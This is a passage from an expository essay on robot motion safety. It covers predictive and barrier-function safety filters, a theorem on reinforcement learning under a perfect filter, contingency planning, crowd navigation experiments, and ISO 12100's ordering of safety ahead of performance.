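A predictive filter can check an action without knowing the whole safe set. It simulates the planner's action for one step, then the backup action until the robot reaches a state known to be safe, such as standing still. If the simulated robot gets there without an accident, the filter accepts the planner's action. Otherwise the robot follows the backup, which the previous check showed would work.

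If the robot at the wall makes this check every 0.1 s, it covers 0.15 m between checks and may start braking up to 0.15 m sooner than it must. The simulation must also cover the 0.75 s the robot needs to stop, because a shorter one could not confirm that it can stop. This method takes much less computation than filling in a grid, and it also works in places the robot has no map of. Hsu and his co-authors show that a robot in an unmapped but motionless building will never hit anything if its filter allows only actions after which it can still stop within the space it has already seen to be clear.

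The weakness of this approach is that the filter tests the backup instead of the plan itself. It can reject a plan that would be safe if the robot completed it, only because the robot couldn't back out halfway.

In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a narrow hallway with a side pocket where it could shelter. An obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly came through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The robot's backup was to retreat to the pocket, or to stay put if it had reached its goal.

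One predictive filter checked whether the robot could still switch to the backup after one more 0.1 s step. It left the planner in charge 55.3% of the time. A barrier-function filter built around the same backup left it in charge 28.8% of the time. Under both, the robot went back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached and never reached the goal. A third filter, gatekeeper, checked up to 10 s ahead for any moment at which switching to the backup would work. It left the planner in charge 87.5% of the time, and the robot let the obstacle pass once and reached its goal.

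In a second simulation, on a five-lane highway, the car's own lane was clear. The first two filters still made it change lanes, because changing lanes was the backup and they triggered it before it could become impossible. With Gatekeeper, the car drove straight on. The results are averages over five runs of each scenario, and the hallway seems designed to show the problem. But the robots had the same backup and planner, so the failure to reach the goal was avoidable.

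### A theorem about learning under a filter

The planners in these examples are fixed, but many newer robots learn their planner by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually shifts toward those that earn more reward. Researchers have often suspected that a filter would spoil this process by constantly overriding the program.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, proved that it need not. Leaving aside some technical conditions, they assume that:

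- training always starts inside the maximal safe set, which is not empty;
- the way the world responds to actions does not change over time, and neither do the rewards, which are bounded;
- a perfect filter exists, which passes every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one.

Under these assumptions, the robot never leaves the safe set, even early in training when it still plans badly. Any learning method that reliably converges without a filter also converges with one. A planner within a small amount ε of the best result possible under the filter is also within ε of the best result any safe planner could achieve.

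The proof of the last claim is short. Write φ(x, a) for the action that comes out of the filter when the planner proposes a in state x. Let r be the reward, x′ the next state, E the average over chance, and γ a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The best long-run value under the filter satisfies

V(x) = max over all a [ r(x, φ(x, a)) + γ E V(x′) ]

As a runs through every possible action, φ(x, a) runs through exactly the safe ones, because the filter turns unsafe actions into safe ones and leaves safe ones alone. The equation is therefore the same as

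V(x) = max over safe a [ r(x, a) + γ E V(x′) ]

which defines the best value for a planner that only ever considers safe actions. Since γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so the two best values are equal.

A safety filter is practical because it lets engineers divide the work. One team can build the filter without knowing what job the robot will do, and another can train the planner without teaching it about safety. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) extends the idea to contests between two robots. If both train behind perfect filters and reach an equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to another safe strategy.

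The proof depends on both halves of the definition of a perfect filter. If the filter blocks some safe actions, φ(x, a) no longer covers all of them, and the best planner may need one of the missing ones. The planner also has to train with the filter in place. Attaching a perfect filter to an already trained planner keeps the robot safe, but the theorem no longer applies to how well the robot performs.

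### What "no loss" is measured against

Oh and colleagues conclude that the supposed trade-off between safety and performance "is not inherent". That is right if one compares the filtered robot with the best safe robot, as the theorem does, but a robot that is free to take risks may still do better. At the wall, the best safe trip takes 13.7 s and the best trip of any kind takes 13.3 s. Under the theorem's assumptions, filtering causes no loss beyond the 0.4 s that safety requires.

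Even a perfect filter would lose 2.7 s a trip at the corridor door. The theorem requires safety with probability one, so the filter has to slow the robot just as much whether a person might step out once in ten trips or once in a million. Someone who wants to weigh delay against harm could therefore accept the proof and still think that the best safe robot is too slow.

The theorem also assumes that the robot knows its state. The corridor robot doesn't, because it cannot see whether anyone is behind the door frame.

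Oh and his co-authors tested their approach on a simulated car in two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling as fast as possible inside a square of walls. With a filter that simulated the car's escape before each action, the car had no collisions or wall crossings in five training runs of each task. With a second filter, which relied on a learned estimate of V, it had some, but fewer than with either of two training methods that used no filter. Both filtered planners finished with scores at least as high as the unfiltered ones, and the first filter's planner scored significantly higher on the circling task.

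These results are encouraging, but the unfiltered planners also had safety constraints. For one, a collision ended the attempt, which cut off further reward. The other had a limit on safety violations. The experiment therefore compares ways of learning to be safe, and cannot show how fast a car would have gone if nothing had discouraged it from hitting the walls.

Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, do measure the loss against the unfiltered planner. If J is a planner's expected total reward, they prove that

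J(filtered) ≥ J(unfiltered) − √2 γA√δ/(1 − γ)²

Here δ measures how far the filter can shift the planner's choices, and A is the most that a single action can change the expected reward. The bound confirms that a filter lowers the reward very little if it barely shifts those choices, but it is too loose to be of much practical use. With γ = 0.99, the value that Oh and his co-authors used to train their planners, the possible loss is about 14,000 times A√δ, so the bound is informative only when δ is tiny.

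### When the safe set is an estimate

Oh's simulated car had 40 sensor readings in one task and 72 in the other, far more than the six variables exact computation can handle. Like most researchers working on complex robots, his team trained neural networks to estimate the safe set. If a network misclassifies a dangerous state as safe, the robot may crash. The opposite error reduces the robot's performance without making it safer.

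Designers can limit the damage from a network's errors by giving it less to learn. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses the fact that V can never exceed the present margin. For a robot approaching a wall, the margin is the distance d, and V is d minus a correction of v²/4 for the robot's momentum. His networks learn only the correction, which cannot be negative, so even a large error cannot make the inside of a detected obstacle count as safe. Errors can still cause the robot to brake at the wrong time. One of his methods handles robots with up to 13 variables, which is about twice the usual limit but far fewer than a humanoid needs.

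In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a filter for a humanoid with 29 joints. While walking near an area it had to avoid, the simulated robot had a safety rate of 99.95% and kept 97% of the reward it earned without a filter. They use Oh's theorem to explain why training behind a filter makes sense, but state that it guarantees nothing about their robot because the learned filter only approximates a perfect one.

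They also had to decide what the filter should do when no safe action is left, a case the theorem excludes by assumption. If someone shoves the robot hard enough, it may not be able to keep its balance and stay clear of a person beside it at the same time. Their filter then looks for the least harmful action, and the robot learned to fall away from the person.

Filters can also look for safe actions by trial and error while the robot is moving. Park, Sung and Ahn (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, describe one that works as follows:

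1. Predict where the planner's action would take the robot.
2. From there, draw several hundred random sequences of future actions and simulate each of them.
3. If at least one sequence is safe, accept the planner's action and store the safest sequence as the new backup.
4. If none is, carry out the next action in the backup stored earlier.

They tried it on simulated cars at a junction without traffic lights, in 100 test runs for each number of cars.

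| Cars | Collisions without the filter | Collisions with the filter | Runs in which the filter stepped in | Of these, not heading for a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 38 | 23 |

The last column is the difference between interventions and collisions, since the filter must have intervened in every run where it prevented a collision. In a simulation with no surprises, a perfect filter would intervene only in runs that were heading for a collision. This one intervened unnecessarily in 4% of runs with three cars and 23% with five. Preventing every collision is still a good result, and a brief slowdown at a junction does little harm. But unnecessary interventions grew faster than the collisions it prevented as the junction became busier, which is a bad sign for robots that work in crowds.

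### Safe but stuck

A filter can also stop a robot from finishing its job. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar, and its planner always directs it straight toward the goal. At the edge of the safe set, a barrier-function filter makes the smallest correction that keeps the robot from hitting the pillar, which is to cancel its forward motion. Since the planner's command includes no sideways motion, the robot remains safely stopped there and never reaches the goal.

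Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that the points where a robot gets stuck always lie on the edge of the safe set, and that choosing a different h for the same set does not remove them. For a robot moving in a plane around a single obstacle of limited size, the number of such points is odd, so there is always at least one.

If there is exactly one point where the robot can get stuck, it does little harm, because the robot must approach along one exact line to get stuck there and the slightest nudge sends it around the obstacle. If there are three, one of them is a trap that draws the robot in from a whole region. For one obstacle with a hollow in it, Mestres and his co-authors found traps that remain with any planner that would reliably reach the goal on open ground. *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions* (2025) describes another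 problem, in which robots circle near an obstacle without ever getting away from it.

The way a sampling filter searches can affect whether the robot gets stuck. Park and colleagues compared two ways of drawing the random sequences, using a robot that had to cross a cluttered area with a planner that ignored obstacles. The cross-entropy method draws the sequences from a single cluster, which it gradually moves towards the more promising ones. If that cluster settles on passing an obstacle on the left, the filter may never try the right. Stein variational sampling keeps 12 clusters and pushes them apart, so it can explore several routes at once. The robot reached its goal with Stein variational sampling but ended in deadlock with the cross-entropy method.

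This was a single demonstration, and according to the paper, the outcome depends on how the sampling happens to start. A broader test gave a similar result. The researchers placed the robot at every free position on a fine grid, always at full speed and facing the same way, and counted the positions where each filter overrode the planner. With 757 sequences per decision, the single-cluster filter overrode it at 5,730 positions and the 12-cluster filter at 4,672, about 18% fewer. Drawing ten times as many sequences reduced each figure by less than 3%, so where the sequences were sampled mattered much more than how many were drawn.

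The filter comes with a guarantee about caution, which is unusual. If it draws N sequences, with

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1)

and overrides the planner, then, with confidence 1 − β, the chance that one more draw would have been safe is at most ε. The figure of 757 comes from setting ε to 0.1 and β to 10⁻¹⁶. But the guarantee holds for any way of drawing the sequences, including a bad one. The robot that got stuck had the same guarantee as the robot that reached its goal. Park and his co-authors acknowledge that it is not an absolute measure of how restrictive a filter is.

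It also helps if the planner gives the filter more than one option. Jun and Joa simulated a car with four possible parking places and a planner that rated all four. When a wall blocked the planner's preferred side, a filter that considered only the top-rated option stopped the car near the wall and never parked it in 50 attempts. Their own filter considered all four options together and, looking 2 s ahead, parked the car in 99 of 100 attempts, 50 with the wall and 50 without. Neither filter allowed a collision.

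None of these failures contradicts the theorem, because the stuck robots had either imperfect filters or planners that had not learned to work with them. Zhang and colleagues identify the underlying problem as short-sightedness, since the smallest change to the robot's next action may not be the best one for the whole trip. A planner trained with the filter in place would learn that pushing against a pillar makes no progress, and one that predicts the filter's action can steer around the pillar from the start.

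## How planners prepare for danger without slowing down

A planner that looks several seconds ahead can allow for danger earlier and more gently than a safety filter, which steps in at the last moment, often by braking hard. But the danger is usually a person, so the quality of the plan depends on how well the planner predicts what people will do.

### The robot that freezes in a crowd

Suppose a robot and two people are moving towards each other along a hall 4 m wide. The people are walking side by side, each 1 m from a wall. Everyone moves at 1 m/s and they start 5 m apart, so they will meet in 2.5 s. If the robot's centre must stay 0.5 m from the centre of each person, it has a gap 1 m wide between them. But the people may not walk straight. If the planner allows each of them to drift 0.3 m to either side for every second it looks ahead, then after 2.5 s each person blocks a strip 2 ×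 (0.5 + 0.3 × 2.5) = 2.5 m wide. The two strips cover the whole hall, so the robot stops, although the way between the people is clear.

Trautman and Krause (2010) described the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*. Once a crowd is complicated enough, the planner rates every path forwards as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes pointless detours. They argued that poor prediction has little to do with the problem. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a robot that knew everyone's path exactly would take highly evasive action if it did not expect people to adapt to it. If four people fill a hall shoulder to shoulder and the planner treats their paths as fixed, it will find no gap. People get through such crowds because others shift a little to let them by.

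Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the robot and the people together. Their method uses Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over whole curves, in this case over the paths that someone might take:

1. From the movements so far, work out how likely each path is for each person and for the robot.
2. Combine one path for each of them into a joint future, and make that future less likely if any two of them come too close.
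3. Find the most likely joint future and move the robot one step along its own path in it.
4. Observe everyone again and repeat.

In the second step, the planner multiplies each future's probability by 1 − α exp(−d/2h²) for every pair of agents at every moment. Here d is the distance between the two agents, h sets how much room they keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strictly they keep it. A near-collision makes a future unlikely no matter who causes it, so in the most likely future the robot and a pedestrian often each give way a little.

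### Three months in a cafeteria

In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested this idea in a university cafeteria, where a robot had to cross 6 m of lunchtime crowd. They completed 488 runs in about three months. If the robot came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the researchers counted the run as unsafe.

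| Control method | Unsafe runs | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|
| Planner that expects no cooperation | 63% of 126 | not compared |
| Planner that expects cooperation | 28% of 89 | close to a human operator's |
| The same, with people's likely destinations | 19% of 108 | close to a human operator's |
| Simple planner that only drives straight ahead | none, by design | rises steeply with crowding |
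| Human with a remote control | none, by definition | shortest |

The share of unsafe runs fell by more than half when the robot expected people to make room for it. Knowing where people were probably heading helped less. When the robot expected no cooperation, it often tried to creep along the walls instead of crossing the crowd, but it could not steer precisely enough to avoid hitting the walls.

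The evidence on speed is weaker. The paper gives no crossing times for the planner that expected no cooperation, so the trials don't show how much time expecting cooperation saved. The simple planner is the only slow one in the comparison. It was never unsafe, but it made no progress when there were more than 0.55 people per square metre. It had to wait for the crowd to thin, while the best cooperative planner needed an emergency stop in about a fifth of its runs. Choosing between them is a trade-off between safety and performance, even if both improve on the robot that crept along the walls.

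The human operators are better evidence that a robot can be both safe and quick, because they outperformed every planner at every density. But the rules counted their runs as safe in advance, and even the operators found it extremely hard to steer through crowds of more than 0.8 people per square metre, where all the planners failed consistently. The earlier paper reported that the best planner matched the operators at a density near 1. *Robot navigation in dense human crowds* (2015), the journal version, lowers that figure to nearly 0.8.

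People also have to notice a robot before they can make room for it. Diners could hardly see the first version, a laptop and a camera on a low base, unless the crowd was thin. The researchers built it up to roughly the shape of a human torso and gave it a sun hat and a tablet for a face. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which the researchers admit probably influenced the crowd.

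### One first action, two plans

A contingency plan is an escape plan that the robot keeps available while it carries on with its normal plan. Alsterda, Brown and Gerdes (2019), in *Contingency Model Predictive Control for Automated Vehicles*, built one into model predictive control, a common method in which a computer plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. Their planner does the following many times a second:

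1. Make a normal plan that follows the intended path smoothly, assuming that nothing goes wrong.
2. Make an emergency plan that avoids an accident if a particular danger turns out to be real. It need not be comfortable or efficient.
3. Choose the two plans together, so that both begin with the same action.
4. Carry out that action and start again.

The shared action suits both plans, so the robot never has to decide which one it is following. If the danger appears, the robot accounts for it in the next round of planning.

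This arrangement keeps the cost in ordinary conditions low. Write C(u) for the cost of the best normal plan that begins with action u, and let E be the set of first actions that leave an escape open. At each step, compared with a planner that ignores the danger, the robot gives up

min over u in E of C(u) − min over all u of C(u)

If the best normal action already leaves an escape open, the difference is zero. The later part of the emergency plan might include violent braking, but it appears in neither term because the robot carries it out only if the emergency happens. Only the shared action can reduce normal performance. But the planner chooses a new shared action at every step, so small losses add up for as long as the danger remains possible.

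In the corridor, a single plan that had to work whether or not someone stepped out would make the robot stop short of the door. A contingency planner slows the robot only for the last 2 m. It needs no special rule about doors, provided its model includes the possibility that people will come out of them. The robot still loses the unavoidable 2.7 s.

Alsterda and his co-authors tested the method on an automated Volkswagen turning left at 5 m/s. A car at speed v can't follow a curve with a radius smaller than v²/μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and g is gravitational acceleration. With their figures for friction, the smallest possible radius at 5 m/s is about 10 m on snow and 25 m on ice.

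On a snowy turn with no ice, the ordinary planner kept the car in the middle of the lane. The contingency planner, which allowed for ice, steered early and took the car wide to make the curve gentler, then returned to the middle. This detour was unnecessary but minor. On polished ice, the ordinary planner's car slid off the road, and no manoeuvre could have prevented this once it reached the ice. The contingency planner's car went only 20 cm over the edge.

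The precaution helped and had little downside, though it did not keep the car fully on the road. The researchers fixed the car's speed beforehand and let the planner control only the steering, while noting that slowing down might have been the simplest solution. The experiment therefore can't show the drawback that matters most here, which is how much slower the car would have driven if the planner had controlled the brakes.

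### How long the plans must stay together

The Volkswagen's two plans shared only their first command, which lasted a fiftieth of a second. After that the plans could differ, which assumes the car could determine almost immediately whether the road was icy. A robot may need much longer to determine whether a pedestrian is going to cross.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews planners whose branches share a longer opening stretch. For example, a car approaching a junction may follow one path until it is clear what an oncoming car is doing, then drive on if the other car yields or stop if it turns across its path. The longer the shared stretch, the more preparing for an emergency can restrict normal driving, so a robot that finds out sooner which branch it needs should lose less performance.

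Recent planners extend the idea to harder settings. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce several possible opening stretches and several futures for each, then looks for a plan that works in all the futures that follow one opening. *Provably Safe Decentralized Contingency MPC under State-Only Information and Limited Sensing* (2026) gives every robot in a group its own normal and emergency plans. Each emergency plan must end in a state where the robot can safely remain, because otherwise a robot escaping one neighbor could move into the path of another.

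Zheng and his co-authors argue that a planner should keep both branches while the other driver's behaviour is uncertain, however unlikely one branch is. But they also suggest, as an illustration, that the planner could treat the behaviour as certain once one outcome is more than 95% probable. That rule would be dangerous for rare events. The person behind the corridor door appears on one trip in 1,000, so the planner would drop that branch before the robot set off.

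A contingency planner also prepares only for dangers that someone has specified. The review calls these "known unknowns", events whose form designers know in advance, though they can't say when one will happen. The Volkswagen was ready for ice because the researchers had specified ice as a possible danger.

### Planning with the override in view

A filter and a planner can also work against each other. Suppose a driverless car is trying to overtake someone who may drift into its lane. If the planner doesn't account for the filter, it moves the car alongside, the other driver drifts, and the filter makes the car brake or swerve. The planner then repeats the attempt. The car stays safe, but the trip is slow and uncomfortable.

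Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, put the filter inside the planner's forecast. With φ(x, a) again standing for the filtered action, their planner minimises the expected value of

cost(x₀, φ(x₀, a₀)) + cost(x₁, φ(x₁, a₁)) + …

The planner therefore accounts for the delay from every override its plan is likely to trigger. Suppose that overtaking now would save 1 s, but an override would lose 20 s. If the other driver has a 10% chance of drifting over, the expected loss is 2 s and the car should hang back. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 0.2 s and the car should overtake. The calculation compares only delays, not injuries, because the filter is there to prevent the collision in either case.

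Calculating the best plan exactly would take far too long, so SHARP approximates it:

1. From the other driver's recent movements, estimate which lane they want and how predictable they are.
2. Simulate a small number of futures, chosen so that the filter steps in at different points.
3. Find the actions with the lowest average cost across these futures, including the overrides.
4. Pass the first action through the real filter, carry it out and repeat.

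Hu and his co-authors simulated overtaking on a highway and crossing a junction, each with 50 human drives from a dataset that Waymo released. On average, SHARP reduced the cost by at least 16% compared with a leading planner that had the same filter and made the same predictions about the driver. The cost is a score that the designers defined, so the reduction is not a saving in time. In the overtaking tests, the filter also overrode SHARP less often. The rival planner was penalized for getting close to the other car, but this crude form of caution was less effective at preventing overrides and sometimes interfered with the task.

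Both cars had the same protection, so the gap in their performance was avoidable. With SHARP, a wrong guess about the other driver should delay the car but leave it safe. The planner relies on a guess about what that driver will probably do, but the filter allows for the worst they could do within stated limits.

The recorded drivers could not react to the simulated car, and the planner assumes they won't react. SHARP still did better than its rival in 50 further runs with a simulated driver who did react. The planner would need faster computation to handle several people at once. The car must also observe the other driver's position and actions accurately, which SHARP's designers call "often unrealistic".

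### A margin that follows the person's behaviour

A robot that allows for everything a person might do has to avoid a lot of space. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) instead had the robot check how well its predictions were working and stay well away from people only when the predictions began to fail.

Their robot assumes that a person prefers actions that serve some goal, such as reaching a doorway by the shortest route. If Q(u) measures how well action u serves the goal, the predicted probability of u is proportional to

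exp(βQ(u))

The number β measures the robot's confidence in its model. When β is high, the robot predicts a narrow path to the doorway, but when β is near zero, it predicts that the person might go anywhere.

Suppose someone can either walk straight ahead or sidestep, and a sidestep makes the route 0.3 m longer. The probability of a sidestep is about 5% if β = 10 and almost 50% if β = 0.05. If the robot starts undecided between these two values, five steps straight ahead raise its belief in the confident model (β = 10) to 96%. Two sidesteps then lower it to 18%, and the region the robot avoids grows accordingly. The actual method uses about ten values of β and gradually discounts old observations.

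The planner rejects any point on a path where the chance of a collision exceeds 1%. It treats the highest collision chance at any single moment as the chance for the whole path, which Fisac and his co-authors acknowledge is optimistic. They rely on frequent replanning to correct this.

The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive method with two alternatives, one that kept the robot's confidence high and one that kept it low.

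- *A direct walk to a known goal.* All three robots were about equally safe and equally quick.
- *A detour around a coffee spill that the robot did not know about.* The adaptive robot generally kept further away and also reached its own goal sooner.
- *A walk that ended at an unknown goal.* All three kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster.

These results support the claim that adaptive caution need not slow a robot in ordinary conditions. But the robot that was always cautious did not lose time on the direct walks either, so the adaptive method saved time only when people did something unexpected. The test used a drone that flew at no more than 0.25 m/s in a space less than 4 m across, and the results might differ for a faster robot in a larger building.

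The method also can't react until it detects a person's first odd step, so it gives no warning when someone walks predictably until the last moment and then turns into the robot's path.

*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) widens a safety filter's margin when human behaviour is uncertain and narrows it when behaviour is predictable. It tunes the margin to meet a failure rate the user chooses. Methods like this set their margins from past data, so the guarantee on that rate weakens if new people behave differently from those in the data.

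### Counting a gentle touch as safe

Some jobs leave no room for a margin. A robot that helps someone into a jacket has to move the armhole along the person's arm, and a planner that forbids all contact may find no acceptable way to do it. Li, Figueroa and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics*, therefore counted a plan as safe if the robot either avoids the person or touches them gently. They measured the force of a possible impact by

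(1 + e)|v(robot) − v(person)| / (1/m(robot) + 1/m(person))

where v stands for velocity, m for mass, and e for how much the two bounce apart. A plan must keep this value below a limit, which was 1 in the dressing trials. If the robot's moving part and the person's arm each had a mass of 4 kg and did not bounce, they could touch at a relative speed of up to 0.5 m/s. A robot that moves along with the arm can therefore touch it safely even when both are moving fast.

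The planner works in four steps:

1. Learn from examples how the person's hand moves in response to the robot.
2. Predict the region where the arm could be at each moment, and the range of speeds it could have.
3. Find a path on which the robot is always either outside that region or slow enough, relative to the arm, for a touch to be harmless. The path must end with the robot at rest.
4. Carry out the first action and plan again. If no new path meets the conditions, continue with the previous one and stop at its end.

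Li and her co-authors tested it on one person, using a sleeveless jacket. They varied how far the robot could stray from the arm, to represent armholes of different sizes.

| Greatest distance from the arm | No contact allowed | Gentle contact allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 223.5 s | 29.3 s |
| 8.5 cm | 87.0 s | 23.2 s |
| 9 cm | 25.8 s | 22.6 s |

Allowing gentle contact made the robot more than seven times as fast with the tightest armhole and saved about 3 s with the loosest. When the robot had to avoid contact, it spent much of its time gathering data, until it could predict the arm's movement precisely enough for the gap between the arm and the edge of the armhole. A robot that already had data on its user might therefore have been much quicker under the rule against contact.

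Strictly speaking, this method lowers the safety standard. It still allows every plan that avoids contact, and it allows many others, so the best available plan can only get faster. The time saved doesn't show that the planner has become better at avoiding people. In their simulations, Li and her co-authors also found that the robot finished in fewer steps when they permitted harder impacts. A designer in a hurry could keep raising the impact limit and describe each increase as an improvement in efficiency.

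The real aim is to avoid hurting people, not to avoid all contact. A human carer helping someone into a jacket routinely touches their arm. A rule that makes the robot take almost four minutes to avoid a harmless touch protects nobody, so replacing it corrects a badly chosen constraint. This defence depends on the limit being based on evidence about injury and discomfort, and on the person having agreed to be touched. Someone whom a robot is helping into a jacket has presumably agreed, unlike a stranger in a corridor.

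The new rule is also looser than it needs to be. An earlier definition of safety allowed contact only where necessary or unavoidable. This planner does not favor plans that avoid contact, so the robot could brush against someone to save a second.

The proof of safety assumes that a person always responds in the same way to the same situation, and it requires wide margins for error in the learned model. In the experiments, the researchers used a fixed, less conservative margin so that the robot could finish its task. The trials are therefore weaker evidence of the planner's safety than the theorem would suggest.

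### When people do not behave as predicted

The main objection to all these methods is that they save time by predicting what people will do, and those predictions may be wrong. The cafeteria researchers wrote that their own assumption about how people move was "presumably" untrue.

Simulations can hide the problem. Many of them use ORCA, a model in which pedestrians share the work of avoiding one another. According to *TASC* (2026), real pedestrians don't reliably do this, and planners based on ORCA fail when they don't. In the simulated crowds of *Optimal-Horizon Social Robot Navigation in Heterogeneous Crowds* (2026), some pedestrians ignore the robot, which makes the test harder, but all of them still follow ORCA. Many demonstrations in dense crowds also don't test the planner at densities beyond those it was trained on, according to *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026).

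*PopNavShift* (2026) offers a more direct test, replaying the same 312 encounters with eight populations of pedestrians and three robot controllers. The pavements, starting positions and controllers stay the same while the pedestrians' behaviour changes, so the test can reveal a planner that works well only among the people it was designed for.

Real-world trials give mixed evidence. In *HiCrowd* (2026), a robot travelled through a busy science museum 20 times, often past about ten people, without colliding or freezing. But a supervisor had to hold its handle throughout, and visitors may have been making room for the supervisor. In *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026), people in an outdoor gym often blocked a robot's path and did not cooperate, and the robot turned aside to let them pass.

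In *CoopUQ* (2026), two robots crossed furnished rooms while up to three people, who had not been told to avoid them, walked around. Some runs timed out, mostly because a robot slowed down or went back and forth to stay safe among people and furniture. When people surrounded a robot, it sometimes hit a wall. The planner was designed to cope with uncertain predictions, but it still had a milder form of the freezing robot problem that Trautman and Krause described in 2010.

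SHARP answers the objection best, by using predictions for speed and leaving safety to a filter that doesn't rely on them. This works on a road, where there is usually space to brake, but it would not have worked in the cafeteria. The robot there needed half a second to stop from full speed, and someone walking at 1 m/s covers half a metre in that time. A filter that required the robot to be at rest before anyone could reach it would need at least half a metre of clear floor on every side. At 0.8 people per square metre, the centres of neighbouring people are only about 1.1 m apart, so there would be no room left for the robot itself. In a crowd that dense, the robot must either rely on people to make way or wait until some of them leave, as the simplest planner in the cafeteria did.

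## The case for putting safety first and accepting the loss

A robot that puts safety first discards every plan that breaks a safety constraint, then picks the fastest of those that remain. If a crowd is too dense for any safe plan, the robot waits as long as necessary. At the corridor door, it accepts the 2.7 s delay however rarely anyone steps out.

### Harm that nobody can undo

If a parcel arrives late, the company can apologise and run its robots for an extra hour, but it can't undo a death or a crushed hand. This difference matters most when a designer doesn't yet know how dangerous a robot is. A company that doesn't know how many people use the corridor door could slow the robot there for the first 10,000 trips. It would lose about 7.4 hours and gain a record of how often someone stepped out. If nobody did, it could raise the speed. Starting at full speed would produce the same record,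 but if someone steps out once in every 1,000 trips, the robot would hit about ten people in the process.

An overly cautious robot wastes time until someone corrects it, but correcting a robot that moves too fast doesn't help the people it has already hurt. This is a strong reason to start cautiously, but a weaker reason to stay cautious once there is evidence of how safely the robot performs. Lost time can also do permanent harm, as when a stalled car delays an ambulance. And most people accept a small risk of death for a small convenience, as when they cross a busy road to buy a newspaper.

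### People who never agreed to the risk

Whoever crosses the road for a newspaper chooses the risk and gets the newspaper. The person behind the corridor door does neither.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving considered when programmers may write software that will foreseeably harm somebody. It compared this to compulsory vaccination, which lowers everyone's risk but injures a few people who can't be identified beforehand. The commission thought that programming a car to minimise the number of victims could be justifiable in the same way if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. The programming would then have been in the interests even of the people the car later harmed.

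A robot that passes the door at full speed fails this test, because it raises the risk only for people who use the doorway. The commission was again discussing unavoidable accidents, but its reasoning applies well to everyday speed.

Lack of consent isn't enough to justify the whole view, though. Lorries are allowed on the road even though cyclists never agreed to share it with them. No company could get consent from everyone its robots might meet, so requiring it would keep robots out of public places. The lack of consent is a better argument for having someone other than the company decide how much risk is acceptable than for allowing no risk.

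### Dangers that nobody listed

A designer can guard precisely only against dangers that have been identified. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), which reproduces an international guide to risk assessment, calls hazard identification the most important step because people can reduce a risk only once they have found it. Teams often start from a checklist, and an inexperienced team may not notice that it is incomplete. Working through every way each part could go wrong is more thorough but can take far too long.

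Testing fills the gaps slowly. Suppose a robot has an accident with a small probability p on each trip, and its makers run 1/p trips. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the chance of seeing no accident at all is

(1 − p)^(1/p) ≥ e⁻² ≈ 14%

If a person steps out at the door once in 1,000 trips on average, the corridor robot has about a 37% chance of making 1,000 trips at full speed without meeting them. It would need about 3,000 trips to have a 95% chance of meeting them at least once. If the person stepped out once in a million trips, it would need about three million trips, or 15 months of driving without a break.

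Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors want self-driving cars to have no more than one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers. Demonstrating that would take around 30 billion miles of driving, and they argue that changing a single line of the planning software would mean starting the test again.

ISO 12100, the international standard on designing safe machines, tells designers to assume that any hazard will eventually hurt someone unless they do something about it. Standards Malaysia's *MS ISO 12100* (2012), which adopts the 2010 ISO text unchanged, also warns that a clean accident record does not show that the risk is low. Designers must consider the worst injury they can foresee, even if it is improbable.

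A general precaution such as a low speed also helps against dangers that nobody listed. At 0.5 m/s the corridor robot can stop within 0.4 m and has one ninth of the kinetic energy it would have at 1.5 m/s, which helps whether it meets a person at an unmapped door, a child on a tricycle or a man on a ladder. The 24 s that the crawling robot loses is pure waste only if nobody can appear anywhere else in the corridor. If the map may be wrong, some of that time is a safeguard against unexpected encounters.

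But the same argument would support 0.25 m/s, and then 0.1 m/s, since there is always some unlisted danger for which the robot is still too fast. Not knowing every danger is a reason to have a safety margin, but it doesn't determine how large the margin should be. Checking the map once a month might also protect people better than driving slowly every day.

### Where the ordering is written down

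ISO 12100 sets designers the goal of "the greatest practicable risk reduction". In pursuing it, they must take account of four factors "in the following order of preference":

1. the safety of the machine throughout its life;
2. its ability to do its job;
3. how easy it is to use;
4. what it costs to make, run and dismantle.

A second ordering in the standard affects robots more directly. Designers must first try to make the machine itself harmless. If they can't practicably do enough that way, they add guards and protective devices. They rely on warnings and instructions only after that. The stated reason is that "even well-designed safeguarding can fail or be violated".

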